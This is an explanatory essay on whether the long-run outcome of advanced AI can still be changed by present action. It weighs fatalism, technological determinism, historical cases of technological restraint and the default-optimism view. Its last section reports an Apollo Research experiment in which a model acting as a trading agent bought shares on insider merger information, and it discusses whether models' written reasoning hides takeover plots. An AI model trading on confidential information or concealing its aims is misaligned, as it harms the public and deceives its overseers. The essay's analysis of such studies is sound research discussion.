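# Is the long-run outcome of advanced AI still open to present action?

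## What it means to call the future open

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether its long-run outcome is still open, meaning that what people do now can make it lastingly better or worse, or whether something has already settled it. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman put the open view in one line: the long-term future of intelligent life is "currently unpredictable and undetermined". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans can do. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to it.)

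Calling the future open combines two claims, that it is unpredictable and that it is undetermined. The first is about the people trying to predict the future, who lack good grounds for saying how things will go, and the second is about the world. Either can be true while the other is false. A pupil holding an exam result in a sealed envelope can't predict it, but nothing the pupil does now will change it. Onlookers can predict that a driver coming up to a red light will almost certainly stop, but whether the car stops still depends on whether she brakes.

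The three authors call the future "undetermined" to contrast their position with views on which it is "basically determined today", not to make a point about physics. Examples are the views that humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years, that natural selection will drive intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, or that moral reflection will lead everyone to the same goal. When they discuss how stable a society is, the authors treat probability as the forecast of an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one, but who still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. By that standard, a future is undetermined if even this observer would divide the probability among very different outcomes. The claim is moderate, since the authors allow that the future may not be "very contingent, from where we stand today", and their main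 argument is about a later point, when AGI could make one of many outcomes permanent.

But the same observer would also spread the odds if the outcome depended entirely on the weather, in which case nobody could do anything about it. A future can be unpredictable and undetermined without being open in the sense that would interest a government or a research laboratory.

### Ignorance, chance and dependence

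People usually think of the past as closed and the future as open. In his 2011 survey *The Open Future*, the philosopher Stephan Torre considers several accounts of what they mean by this.

One explanation is that the future is open because nobody knows it. Torre finds this inadequate. Someone with severe amnesia may know as little about the past as about the future and still regard the past as fixed. And a man may know that he will eat porridge tomorrow and still regard his breakfast as up to him.

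Another possible meaning is chance, or physical indeterminism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Carl Hoefer loosely defines determinism as the view that the way things are at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. Indeterminism is the view that they don't. Torre points out that people would go on treating the future as open and the past as closed even if physicists showed the world to be deterministic. He adds that indeterministic laws leave several pasts as well as several futures compatible with the present, so they cannot be what sets the future apart. Indeterminism also doesn't guarantee that people can influence what happens. If a city's fate depends on whether one radioactive atom decays before noon, physics leaves that fate open, but the inhabitants can do nothing about it.

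Hoefer distinguishes ignorance from chance, which are easily confused because both leave people guessing. Some deterministic systems are so sensitive to their starting conditions that no finite observer could forecast them, while parts of an indeterministic world might be highly predictable. The poor record of forecasters is therefore not evidence about whether physics leaves the outcome of AI open.

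Torre himself prefers to explain openness in terms of power. The future is open because people can affect it, and the past is closed because they cannot. He illustrates this with the philosopher David Lewis's account of openness as counterfactual dependence, which holds that if the present had been different, the future would have been different too, but the past would have been the same. For example, dropping a coffee mug now would change the state of the floor a minute from now, but not its state yesterday.

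Only this last sense, dependence on action, matters for the question about AI, because people who ask it want to know whether acting would do any good. This sense is compatible with determinism. In a deterministic world, the present state and the laws of nature determine later states, and the present state includes what people decide. A different decision would therefore lead to a different result under the same laws. For an engineer's purposes, the mechanical laws governing a bridge are deterministic, yet whether the bridge stays up depends on how many bolts the builder fits.

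Some philosophers think this sense of openness is too weak. Torre quotes John MacFarlane, who argues that if only one future will in fact happen, the alternatives are possible only in the sense that nobody knows which one it is. The reply on Lewis's side is that MacFarlane wrongly infers what must happen from what will happen. Kadri Vihvelin reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) that almost all philosophers agree that truths about what a person will do are consistent with that person's being able to do something else.

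Philosophers still dispute whether determinism leaves room for free will. Incompatibilists, who think it does not, would say that the builder in a deterministic world could not have chosen otherwise. They can still accept that the bridge would have come down with fewer bolts. Even if they are right that the choice was not free, the outcome still depended on it.

### The idle argument

Fatalism is the view that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hoefer distinguishes it from determinism by what guarantees the outcome. Fatalists attribute the outcome to something like the will of the gods or a purpose built into the universe, while determinists hold that it comes about through ordinary causes, including human action.

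Cicero's *On Fate* (44 BC) sets out an ancient argument that if the future is fated, action is pointless. If a sick man is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, and if he is fated to die, he will die either way. One or the other must be fated, so calling a doctor is pointless. Philosophers named this the idle argument because anyone who accepted it would give up acting altogether. Cicero notes that the same conclusion can be reached without fate, from the premise that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

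Cicero reports an answer from Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC and himself believed in fate. Chrysippus distinguished between simple and complex events. If fate has fixed the day of Socrates's death, that event is simple, because he will die that day whatever he does. But Laius cannot father Oedipus without sleeping with a woman, and Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Those events are complex because they include the steps that lead to them. Recovery from an illness can also be complex. If fate has arranged for the man to recover through the doctor, then calling the doctor is as much a part of fate as the recovery. In the English translation, Chrysippus calls such paired events "condestinate".

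Hugh Rice, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on fatalism, judges Chrysippus's reply to the idle argument "exactly right", since the argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises. He cautions that fatalism might still pose a problem for rational deliberation in some other way, because Chrysippus has shown only that the idle argument fails to prove that it does.

Critics usually object that Chrysippus's argument explains why calling the doctor matters but leaves the patient without free will. Keith Seddon, a scholar of Stoicism quoted in Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will*, objects that if earlier causes produced both the telephone call and the cure, it is hard to see in what sense the caller exercised free will. Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, rejected the whole class of condestinate events. According to Cicero, he argued that if prior causes bring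 about everything, then nothing is in our power, but something plainly is, so not everything happens by fate. Either man may be right about freedom, but neither gives a reason to think that the patient would have done as well without the doctor, and the value of calling one depends on that.

The idle argument can also be made about AI, and it has the same flaw as the ancient version. Either AI will turn out well or it will not. If it will, it will do so whether or not anyone works on making it safe, and if it will not, the work is wasted. The flaw is in the words "whether or not", since AI may turn out well because people did the work. A fatalist about AI has to hold that its outcome is simple in Chrysippus's sense, like the day of Socrates's death, and that requires a reason why very different courses of action should all lead to the same outcome. Such reasons may exist, but the fact that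 there will be some outcome is not one of them.

### Influence as a difference in expected value

Dependence comes in degrees, and a definition makes it possible to compare them. Let V be the value of the long-run future. The influence people have in choosing action A over action B is then

influence = E[V | do A] − E[V | do B]

where E[V | do A] is the expected value of the future if they do A: the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability given that action, all added up. The word "do" is there for a reason. Good news can raise someone's estimate of the future without improving the future, and influence counts only what the action brings about. A future is open if, for some pair of actions available now, the difference is large enough to matter.

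Two games of chance show how widely a player's uncertainty about an outcome can differ from her influence over it. In one, the host has already tossed a coin, covered it with a cup and glued the cup to the table. The player gets £100 if the coin shows heads. Her expected winnings are £50 whatever she does, so she has no influence over the result even though she is as uncertain as anyone can be about a coin.

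In the other game, the host will throw a die and pay the player £60 for a six. With a fair die, her expected winnings are £10. If she can swap in a loaded die that shows a six half the time, they rise to £30, so the swap is worth £20. The swap gives her more influence over the result but also makes it harder to predict whether she will win, because the chance of a six rises from one in six to one in two.

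Influence also depends on who is acting. One engineer's choice of employer may shift the expected value of the future by a negligible amount, while an agreement between two governments shifts it considerably. Forethought met the same difficulty when defining lock-in, which it treats as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. It decided against a definition by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which key features of civilisation become almost impossible to change, partly because that definition requires specifying who has which options. The question about AI concerns the options of everyone now able to act, including companies and states, so a person can think that the future is wide open even if she thinks her own influence is negligible.

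### No power, or no knowledge

The definition does not say whose probabilities go into the sum. Suppose, in the coin example, that the host has not glued the cup down, and the player may turn the coin over as long as she does not look. One of her two options, turning the coin or leaving it, is certain to win £100. But she cannot tell which, so on her evidence each is worth £50, and her control over the result does not improve her chances.

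In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney draws this distinction for the future as a whole. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very long run. Tarsney separates two reasons to doubt that anyone can improve the far future. The control challenge, which corresponds to the coin under the glued cup, is that people would lack the power to make an important and persistent difference even if they had all the relevant information. The epistemic challenge, which corresponds to the coin turned blind, is that some available actions would help, but people cannot tell them from actions that do harm or have no substantial effect.

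He then defines both challenges more precisely, using two kinds of probability. Objective chances are the probabilities that a maximally informed person would use. Epistemic probabilities are those that a real person's evidence supports, given their limited ability to reason from it. The control challenge is that, at least in most situations people face today, no available action substantially raises the expected value of the far future as measured by objective chances. The epistemic challenge is that some actions may do so, but none does when expected value is measured by epistemic probabilities. Only the control challenge implies that the future is not open. Someone who accepts the epistemic challenge can agree that a great deal depends on what people do now, but think that knowing this is of little use to them.

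Tarsney finds the epistemic challenge much more plausible than the control challenge. He imagines a person of ordinary strength who knows the objective chances of every consequence of every action. This person could write a book with precise instructions for the most important people and institutions, and include enough new theorems, discoveries and correct predictions to convince them to follow it. It is hard to believe that this would not improve the far future. The thought experiment is a persuasive answer to a sweeping control challenge. It is weaker against the claim that competition leaves no one a real choice, since a rival may believe the book and still gain by ignoring it. Tarsney could reply that a good enough book would explain how to change rivals' incentives, and the dispute would then depend on whether that is possible.

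He says the distinction matters little in practice, because people have to choose on the evidence they have. His own models of how fast effects fade use a single set of probabilities and do not separate the two challenges. He makes an exception for research, because learning more about which actions help could be worth a lot if the obstacle is ignorance, but would change nothing if it is a lack of power.

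### A default is not a fate

Much writing about AI concerns the default outcome, which is what happens if people make no special effort to change course. Default optimism is the view that advanced AI will very probably turn out well without such an effort, and default pessimism is the view that it will very probably turn out badly unless people change course. A good part of the disagreement is about how much deliberate work it will take to align AI systems, which means getting them to pursue the aims their makers or users intend.

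Neither view is fatalism. A claim about the default gives only the expected value of carrying on as now, which is one term of the difference defined above. Fatalism is the much stronger claim that every action anyone could take has that same expected value.

An estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster, whether 5 per cent or 95, is little guide to what action can achieve. The same is true of a patient's chances without treatment. Suppose an infection kills ninety patients in a hundred without treatment and twenty with it. The default is bad, but treatment saves seventy lives. Suppose another infection clears up by itself in ninety cases out of a hundred, and in ninety-nine with a drug. The default is good, but the drug still cures nine more patients. If half the patients with a third disease recover whatever anyone does, the default is neither good nor bad. This is the only one of the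 three diseases for which the idle argument is correct that treatment is pointless.

A default is also different from a forecast, because people may act to change the default outcome. A default pessimist who expects governments and companies to become alarmed and change course in time may be quite hopeful about what will actually happen. Writers at Forethought make a similar distinction about alignment. They suspect that people could solve the problem given enough time and effort, but leave aside whether they will. A default optimist may worry that clumsy intervention will spoil a good outcome. She then believes that the future is open, but that action has more room to make it worse than to make it better.

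A default outcome is inevitable only if people cannot leave the present course, or if every course they could take leads to much the same result.

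## The view that technology and competition fix the outcome

Some people believe that humanity will end up with much the same AI whatever course it takes. Their view is a form of technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and largely fixes the shape of society. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put it briefly to the New York Times in 2019: "Technology happens because it is possible." The newsletter Obsolete quotes him alongside the manifesto of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance faster. The manifesto compares technology and capital to an engine that nobody can stop.

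Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue for the view at greater length in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all the work in the economy. In their view, physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the future course of civilisation, at least "to a first approximation". They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the bottom.

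This argument is better than the idle argument because it gives a cause: if one company or country declines to build a useful machine, another will build it. If the three are right, the arrival of full automation is close to what Chrysippus called a simple event, at least with respect to any one group's decisions.

### From the order of inventions to full automation

The argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call this structure the tech tree and hold that people discover it rather than design it. The dependencies alone would leave people plenty of choice, because many inventions are within reach at any moment. So Barnett and colleagues must also show that people soon make whatever becomes possible, and that different societies end up making the same things.

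The essay cites simultaneous discovery as evidence that technologies appear soon after they become possible. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. The essay also cites the language model GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. Judging by the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, enough computing power to train it first became available around 2020.

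Coincidences like these show that the aluminium process did not depend on Hall. Without him, the world would still have had it in the same year. The coincidences show less about the wider course of technology, since Hall and Héroult could draw on the same published chemistry and hoped to sell to the same kind of industry. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out inventions that were possible long before anyone made them. *Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects examples of such delays. The flying shuttle, which speeds up weaving, appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for some five thousand years. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Both inventions eventually came into use, so a determinist can accept these examples, but must give up the claim that invention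 follows quickly once it is possible.

Barnett and two colleagues cite the Aztecs as evidence that societies converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Spanish and the Aztecs had developed separately for more than ten thousand years. Yet both irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities in grids around public squares, used the concept of zero, and lived under a monarch with tax officials and a standing army. The three conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society facing it will tend to find.

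In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago answers with the example of the wheel. (Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to assist people rather than replace them, so both sides of this exchange have a business interest in it.) The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. They had roads, since the Maya built raised and paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians think they did not use carts because they lacked animals to pull them. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods on their backs.

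The example is a problem for the essay, which lists the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations reached independently. It is less of a problem for the general idea that technology follows efficiency, because carts may not have been worth building without strong draught animals. Drago's better point is that if wheeled transport would have served the Aztecs well, then either societies can choose what to develop or they sometimes miss the best solution. The essay's argument fails if either is true.

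Barnett and colleagues then turn to attempts at prohibition. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press through licences and censorship, but failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Barnett and colleagues conclude that governments can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but cannot forgo it.

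Most of these bans tried to contain something that people had already invented. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on the prospects for regulating AI, argues that this is harder than preventing an invention. According to the essay, innovation needs capital, educated people, the rule of law and a prospect of profit, and countries that flout international rules tend not to attract it. Copying is easier, because the designs exist and the benefits are plain. AI that could do every job lies somewhere between the two cases, because nobody has built it but thousands of people already know how to build its predecessors.

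The last step applies the lesson to AI. A machine could in principle perform any task, so a country that declined to use AI would quickly fall behind the rest. Countries also could not settle for AI that only assists human workers. With a better vacuum, each room still needs a cleaner, but if robots do the whole job, a thousand of them can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The three think the same reasoning covers nearly every job. They conclude that full automation is inevitable and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or leave that to others. They also think it is desirable, mainly because of the medical and material progress it would bring, but their argument that it is inevitable does not depend on this.

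The three allow that people can choose when full automation comes, and that choice alone could leave the future open in the sense that matters. If automation is certain to come but will go much better once engineers have learned to align AI systems reliably, a delay of twenty years could greatly change the expected value of the future. To rule this out, they would have to show that the outcome is about equally good whenever automation arrives.

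### Competition as the mechanism

The history of invention might show a pattern but not its cause. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation he calls military-economic adaptationism. He set it out in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation with a podcast.

Any group can ignore a new technology. But once one group gains wealth or military strength by adopting it, the others must either adopt it too or lose resources and territory to that group. After enough rounds of this, the societies that survive are mostly those that adopted whatever made them strong. Nobody has to want or foresee this result. Other scholars had said that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

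Competitive pressure grows as an idea spreads. Two friends can build anything they like in a shed, but if they want their invention to be everywhere, they must compete for money. A society organised around the invention will eventually have to defend itself against a neighbour. People usually anticipate defeat and adapt before it happens, as when a government reforms its army after reading about a war elsewhere. Dafoe compares this to a wind tunnel, which lets an aircraft designer discard bad wings without crashing any planes.

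Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. In his account, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 200 to 250 years, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the craft was lost. Japan wanted little to do with the outside world and had an ocean to protect it. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, showed what their cannon could do to the shore, and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, the Japanese began learning Western industry as fast as they could.

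Japan is an unusually clear example of the mechanism, and Dafoe himself says that most cases are messier. Several generations of Japanese could live under a different firearms policy from the one competition would have imposed, because their islands were hard to invade. The theory predicts that societies lose this freedom as distances shrink. A determinist about AI can add that distance does not protect one country's software industry from another's.

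Dafoe still thinks that individual choice is real. He developed the theory partly in answer to social constructivists, who are sociologists and historians that study how particular inventions came about and stress the decisions people made along the way. They found, for example, that early bicycle makers had several competing ideas of what a bicycle should be. Dafoe noticed that scholars who look closely at single decisions tend to find choice, while those who look at centuries tend to find determinism, and he thinks both can be right. In his analogy, scientists who study waves made by wind or by stones laugh at a colleague who says that the moon governs the height of the sea, but a person can make ripples by throwing a stone without stopping the tide.

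The history of AI fits this view fairly well. Researchers knew how to train neural networks, the learning systems behind current AI, long before computing power was cheap enough for the method to have much effect. Once the price fell, so many people could experiment that somebody was bound to find what worked. Dafoe concludes that a breakthrough has a window of time, which opens when the computing power exists and closes when any doctoral student can afford it. Choice and luck determine who makes the breakthrough and in which year of the window.

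But a small event can have large effects. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have launched a nuclear war, which would have changed any trend in economic growth. Dafoe accepts the general point. He told 80,000 Hours that in pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room, and that this was one reason he went to work at DeepMind.

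Dafoe, a leading theorist of technological determinism, is not a fatalist. He wants people to know where structural forces will resist their efforts, so that they can work where those forces won't. He is doubtful about attempts to change the order in which technologies arrive, since they require finding two workable paths and predicting where each leads. Even successful work may only bring forward what the market would have supplied. People worried about AI safety helped develop the now standard technique of training models on human ratings of their answers, and Dafoe suggests that without them it might have come perhaps two years later. He still considers early safety work a good bet, and compares it to inventing the seat belt before the car.

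Competition dictates a group's choices only while the group has rivals it cannot make binding agreements with, and that condition could change. Humanity coordinates poorly at present, but some critics of Mechanize expect it to become able to act together, perhaps with the help of AI designed for the purpose, and it could then choose which technologies to develop. Sceptics answer that such a change might take one to five centuries, while the problems of AI will arrive within decades. The critics would need to show that coordination can improve about as fast as AI does. Dafoe gives them some support by noting that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although he thinks that fear of falling behind a rival still influences governments.

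### Nuclear power, cloning and the charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent counterexamples to the view that people build whatever they can. Several rich countries have turned against nuclear power, and nobody routinely clones human beings. They say countries can restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity do about the same job for nearly the same price. They accept that cloning seems a genuine counterexample, but answer that it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. They think the view should be tested on technologies with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite efforts to prevent it.

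Drago objects that the claim has narrowed. At first it was that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place, but now it covers only those that confer a decisive advantage. He also calls the claim unfalsifiable, because a technology counts as decisive if people develop it and not if they don't.

The charge is fair to a careless version of the thesis, but not to every version. Someone can judge how large and how quick a technology's advantage is, and how good the substitutes are, before checking whether people adopted it. The thesis then yields a prediction that could prove false, namely that no society will go for long without a technology that is much better than the alternatives and brings benefits quickly. Aspirin and the machine gun would meet that description by any measure. To refute the prediction, critics need an example of a technology that meets it and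 that people gave up anyway.

Nuclear power comes closer to meeting it than the essay allows. According to *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, some countries accept net costs of tens of billions of dollars a year, and as many as tens of thousands of deaths a year, to do without nuclear power. With losses that large, the substitutes do not work, in the essay's words, "about as well for nearly as cheap". The determinist can reply that even tens of billions of dollars are a small share of a large economy, too little for a country's rivals to overtake it. That reply is reasonable, but it means that competition decides the matter only when a country that abstains would lose its position, and a technology can be very valuable without meeting that standard.

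Cloning shows that a contemporary's sense that a technology is inevitable is weak evidence that it is. In 1998, two years after scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep, Richard Seed, who wanted to clone human beings, said, "If I don't do it, someone else will." *The myth of technological inevitability* quotes him from the archive of WIRED magazine. People now apply the same reasoning to AI. Barnett and colleagues may be right that the benefits of cloning would come too slowly for competition to force its use, since a cloned genius would need twenty years to grow up. But Seed had the same facts and still thought human cloning was inevitable. Restraint that has lasted a generation is also not obviously a failure, because a delay that long in the arrival of AGI would be among the largest effects that anyone has proposed to bring about.

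The essay's remark that people can decline a technology whenever a good substitute exists also suggests a way of steering, which is to try to create the substitute. Drago's example is renewable energy. Wind and solar power could not at first compete with fossil fuels, but governments and investors paid for them because they feared the effects of burning coal and oil. Costs fell as production grew, and once renewable energy could compete on price, competition worked in its favour. Adopting it decades earlier or later makes a large difference to the climate, even if solar power would have become cheap eventually, as a determinist might say. Dafoe does suspect that people often overstate how much depended on early choices between technologies.

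Drago hopes for something similar in AI. He wants developers to favour systems that make people more productive, so that these gain customers and improve faster than systems that replace people. He grants that he cannot guarantee success. Part of his case was that the AI agents of 2025 were clumsy, which helped products that kept a human in charge, but that advantage has shrunk as agents have improved. The cleaning robot remains a serious problem for his argument, because a product that needs a person in every room is hard to sell against one that doesn't. Solar panels did not face this problem, since a kilowatt-hour is worth the same to its buyer whatever its source.

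### Technologies that states declined to build

Maas has assembled a much longer list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. It has about 160 candidate cases, though he says many still need a good deal of investigation. His Verfassungsblog essay describes some of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a nuclear bomb with a yield of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons that would have spread "death dust". A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early computer network resembling the internet. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered.

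He argues that people underestimate how common such restraint is because weapons that nobody built get little attention. When historians come across one, they tend to assume that it would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to get it. Sometimes they are right, but in other cases the records point to political instability, quarrels between departments or diplomatic bargaining as the reason, and in a few to real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion.

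These cases refute the claim that states always build the powerful weapons within their reach. They can't show how often states hold back, because a list of refusals leaves out the times when states could have held back but didn't. Some of the explanations are also open to dispute. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to a belief that petrol engines were more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time may explain it just as well.

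The figure for nuclear programmes is hard to apply to AI. Most states that started a programme turned back, despite what they might have gained, but some built nuclear weapons. Restraint by most states helps a great deal if the danger of a technology lies in too many states having it, but is not enough if a single developer anywhere could cause the harm. There is disagreement about which of these cases describes advanced AI.

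Maas has other reasons to be cautious about AI. Projects that a state dropped on its own were often far from completion, with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way. Often a single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. But AI has profitable products at every stage and many competing developers. It also lacks many of the features that have helped countries agree to ban particular weapons. He concludes that the history should make people less pessimistic about restraint, but not highly optimistic.

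AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports on Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of civilian technologies that some people had strong reasons to use. Besides nuclear power, they cover geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a treatment or vaccine. No law expressly forbids geoengineering, but opposition from scientists and activists has been enough to hold it back. None of these technologies, however, offers its users the commercial or military lead that AI developers expect from their work.

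A determinist may object that many of the cases of divergent technology come from premodern societies, which were too unlike today's to count. In *No True Scotland*, Maas examines several tests of whether a society was truly technological, such as whether it built great monuments or outlasted its neighbours, and finds none defensible. The most appealing test is whether a society led towards the industrial revolution. But historians disagree about what caused that revolution, with candidates ranging from cheap coal to the printing press to a culture of improvement, so they also disagree about which earlier inventions contributed to it. If determinists dismiss every society that took another route as not truly technological, no evidence could count against their view.

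Maas is right that such cases belong in the evidence, but Dafoe's theory offers a principled reason to give them less weight. Under the theory, societies diverge while they are apart and converge when they meet. Aztec Mexico had no carts, and it fell to Spain two years after Cortés landed. Its lack of carts is therefore evidence against the idea that every society finds the same solutions by itself, but it hardly counts against the idea that competition spreads them.

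### Whether evolution repeats itself

Barnett and colleagues also draw support from biology. Vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes squid and octopuses) independently evolved camera-like eyes, each with a lens, an iris and a retina. Drago answers that humans have two eyes and spiders eight, and that millions of species survive by very different means. Such examples cannot settle how repeatable evolution is, because nobody can rerun the history of life, although laboratories can come very close to doing this with bacteria.

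In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestral strain. He kept them in identical conditions and fed them glucose. Each day his team moved a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid, and every 500 generations they froze a sample that they could later revive. The liquid also contained citrate, which this species normally cannot use when oxygen is present. The populations changed in many of the same ways. All twelve came to grow faster than their ancestor, and their cells became larger. For more than 30,000 generations none could live on citrate, but by generation 31,500 one population could, and its numbers rose sharply.

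Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski, who published the finding in 2008, wanted to know whether this was a rare accident that could have happened to any of the populations at any time. So they revived frozen samples from different points in that population's history and let them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations were significantly more likely to evolve the ability. They concluded that some earlier mutation, present by generation 20,000, had made the ability easier to evolve.

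Biologists and economists call this path dependence, meaning that a later state depends on which of several possible earlier events took place. The twelve populations had the same ancestor and the same food, but one gained an ability the others lacked because of a change that seemed unimportant at the time. If inventions work the same way, the same physical laws and incentives do not guarantee the same result.

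Determinists have a good answer. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew the same species in conditions that rewarded citrate use much more strongly, and isolated 46 independent strains that could use it, some after as few as 12 generations. Strong and immediate selection produced in weeks what weak selection had produced once in about fifteen years. Barnett and colleagues say much the same about technologies with large and quick advantages. Bacteria are in any case an imperfect guide to engineers, who can see what a rival has made and copy it. Copying should make technology converge more than evolution does, but it also spreads whatever design happened to come first.

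### What a fixed order of inventions would leave undecided

Even if the three are right about all of this, and humanity will develop roughly the same machines in roughly the same order whatever anyone does, the value of the long-run future would still depend on who controls the machines, what aims they serve and how people share the gains.

In many historical cases, the same technology was followed by very different results. Printers in China used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had a smaller effect there, partly because Chinese requires thousands of characters and a European alphabet only a few dozen. China largely kept silk-making from spreading west for several hundred years, although foreigners had every reason to want it, and the profits stayed in China. Nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues treat as the true test of control, have existed since 1945. The number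 of warheads has since risen and fallen by tens of thousands, and no country has used one in war after 1945. The invention of the bomb may have been settled early, but states could still decide how many to keep and whether to use them.

By Matthew Barnett's own account, the arrival of full automation does not settle how good the outcome is. In an article that Drago quotes, he estimated a roughly one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence level within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. He does not conclude that people will starve, because they might live on investments, welfare payments or charity. So the same fully automated economy could support everyone in comfort or leave most people destitute, depending on who owns the machines and how governments use tax revenue. Barnett has also written that people might lose their wealth through expropriation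 or violent revolution, and that AGI might then be bad for human welfare.

A determinist can answer that competition also selects ownership, aims and distribution. If one country taxes its machines heavily to support its citizens, investors may move to a country that doesn't. If one company builds AI systems that refuse profitable but harmful work, it may lose customers to a company with fewer scruples. The strongest combination of these traits would then spread, as the steamship did. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the typical person's health and welfare probably declined after people took up farming. Farming societies still spread across most of the world, because they were strong.

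This is the most serious form of the determinist view, since it concerns how good the future will be and not just which technologies it will have. It is also much harder to establish than the claim about inventions. Competition acts only on differences that affect strength, and only as fast as rivals can exploit them. In another of Dafoe's examples, Britain kept local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government, until they became too expensive and a national grid replaced them. Rich countries today differ widely in how much they tax and whom they support, and the frugal ones have not driven out the generous. For competition to fix the outcome of AI, it would have to remove almost all of this room for variation, so that a society could survive with only one way of owning the machines and sharing what they produce.

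## The view that advanced AI turns out well by default

Competition may leave room for many outcomes, and most of them could be good. Default optimists expect something like this, for largely unrelated reasons. Some expect AI systems to behave as people intend. Others expect economies to spread the benefits of AI, as they did with earlier machines, or expect people who are rich and well advised to agree on what is worth doing. Some optimists accept one of these arguments and doubt the rest.

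### Alignment by default

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, a stage called pre-training. Developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Alignment researchers have long worried about this second stage because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a system trained hard enough on it might come to pursue something nobody wants.

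Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, argues that experience has contradicted this worry. Developers applied more and more reinforcement learning, and the models only got better at doing what developers intended. He thinks this is because models learn what is good and bad from pre-training, and a little further training makes them act on it. He calls this a "basin of alignment", meaning that training pulls a model towards good behaviour from a wide range of starting points. He adds that the reasoning models write out before they act is mostly honest, and that nobody has seen it contain a plot to take over the world. If each model is well aligned, it can also help supervise the training of the next.

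Garriga-Alonso reinterprets some of the best-known examples of bad behaviour. In an experiment by Apollo Research, a model played a trading agent whose colleagues told it about a confidential merger and said everyone was counting on it, and it bought 2,000 shares. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model was guessing at what its bosses wanted but would not say openly. When the experimenters gave clear instructions for or against such conduct, the rate of misbehaviour went to nearly 100 per cent or nearly zero.

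The result is good evidence that the model followed instructions but weaker evidence that it had good values, since a trader with good values would refuse to break the law even when encouraged to. If alignment by default means obedience, whether the outcome is good depends on who instructs the models.

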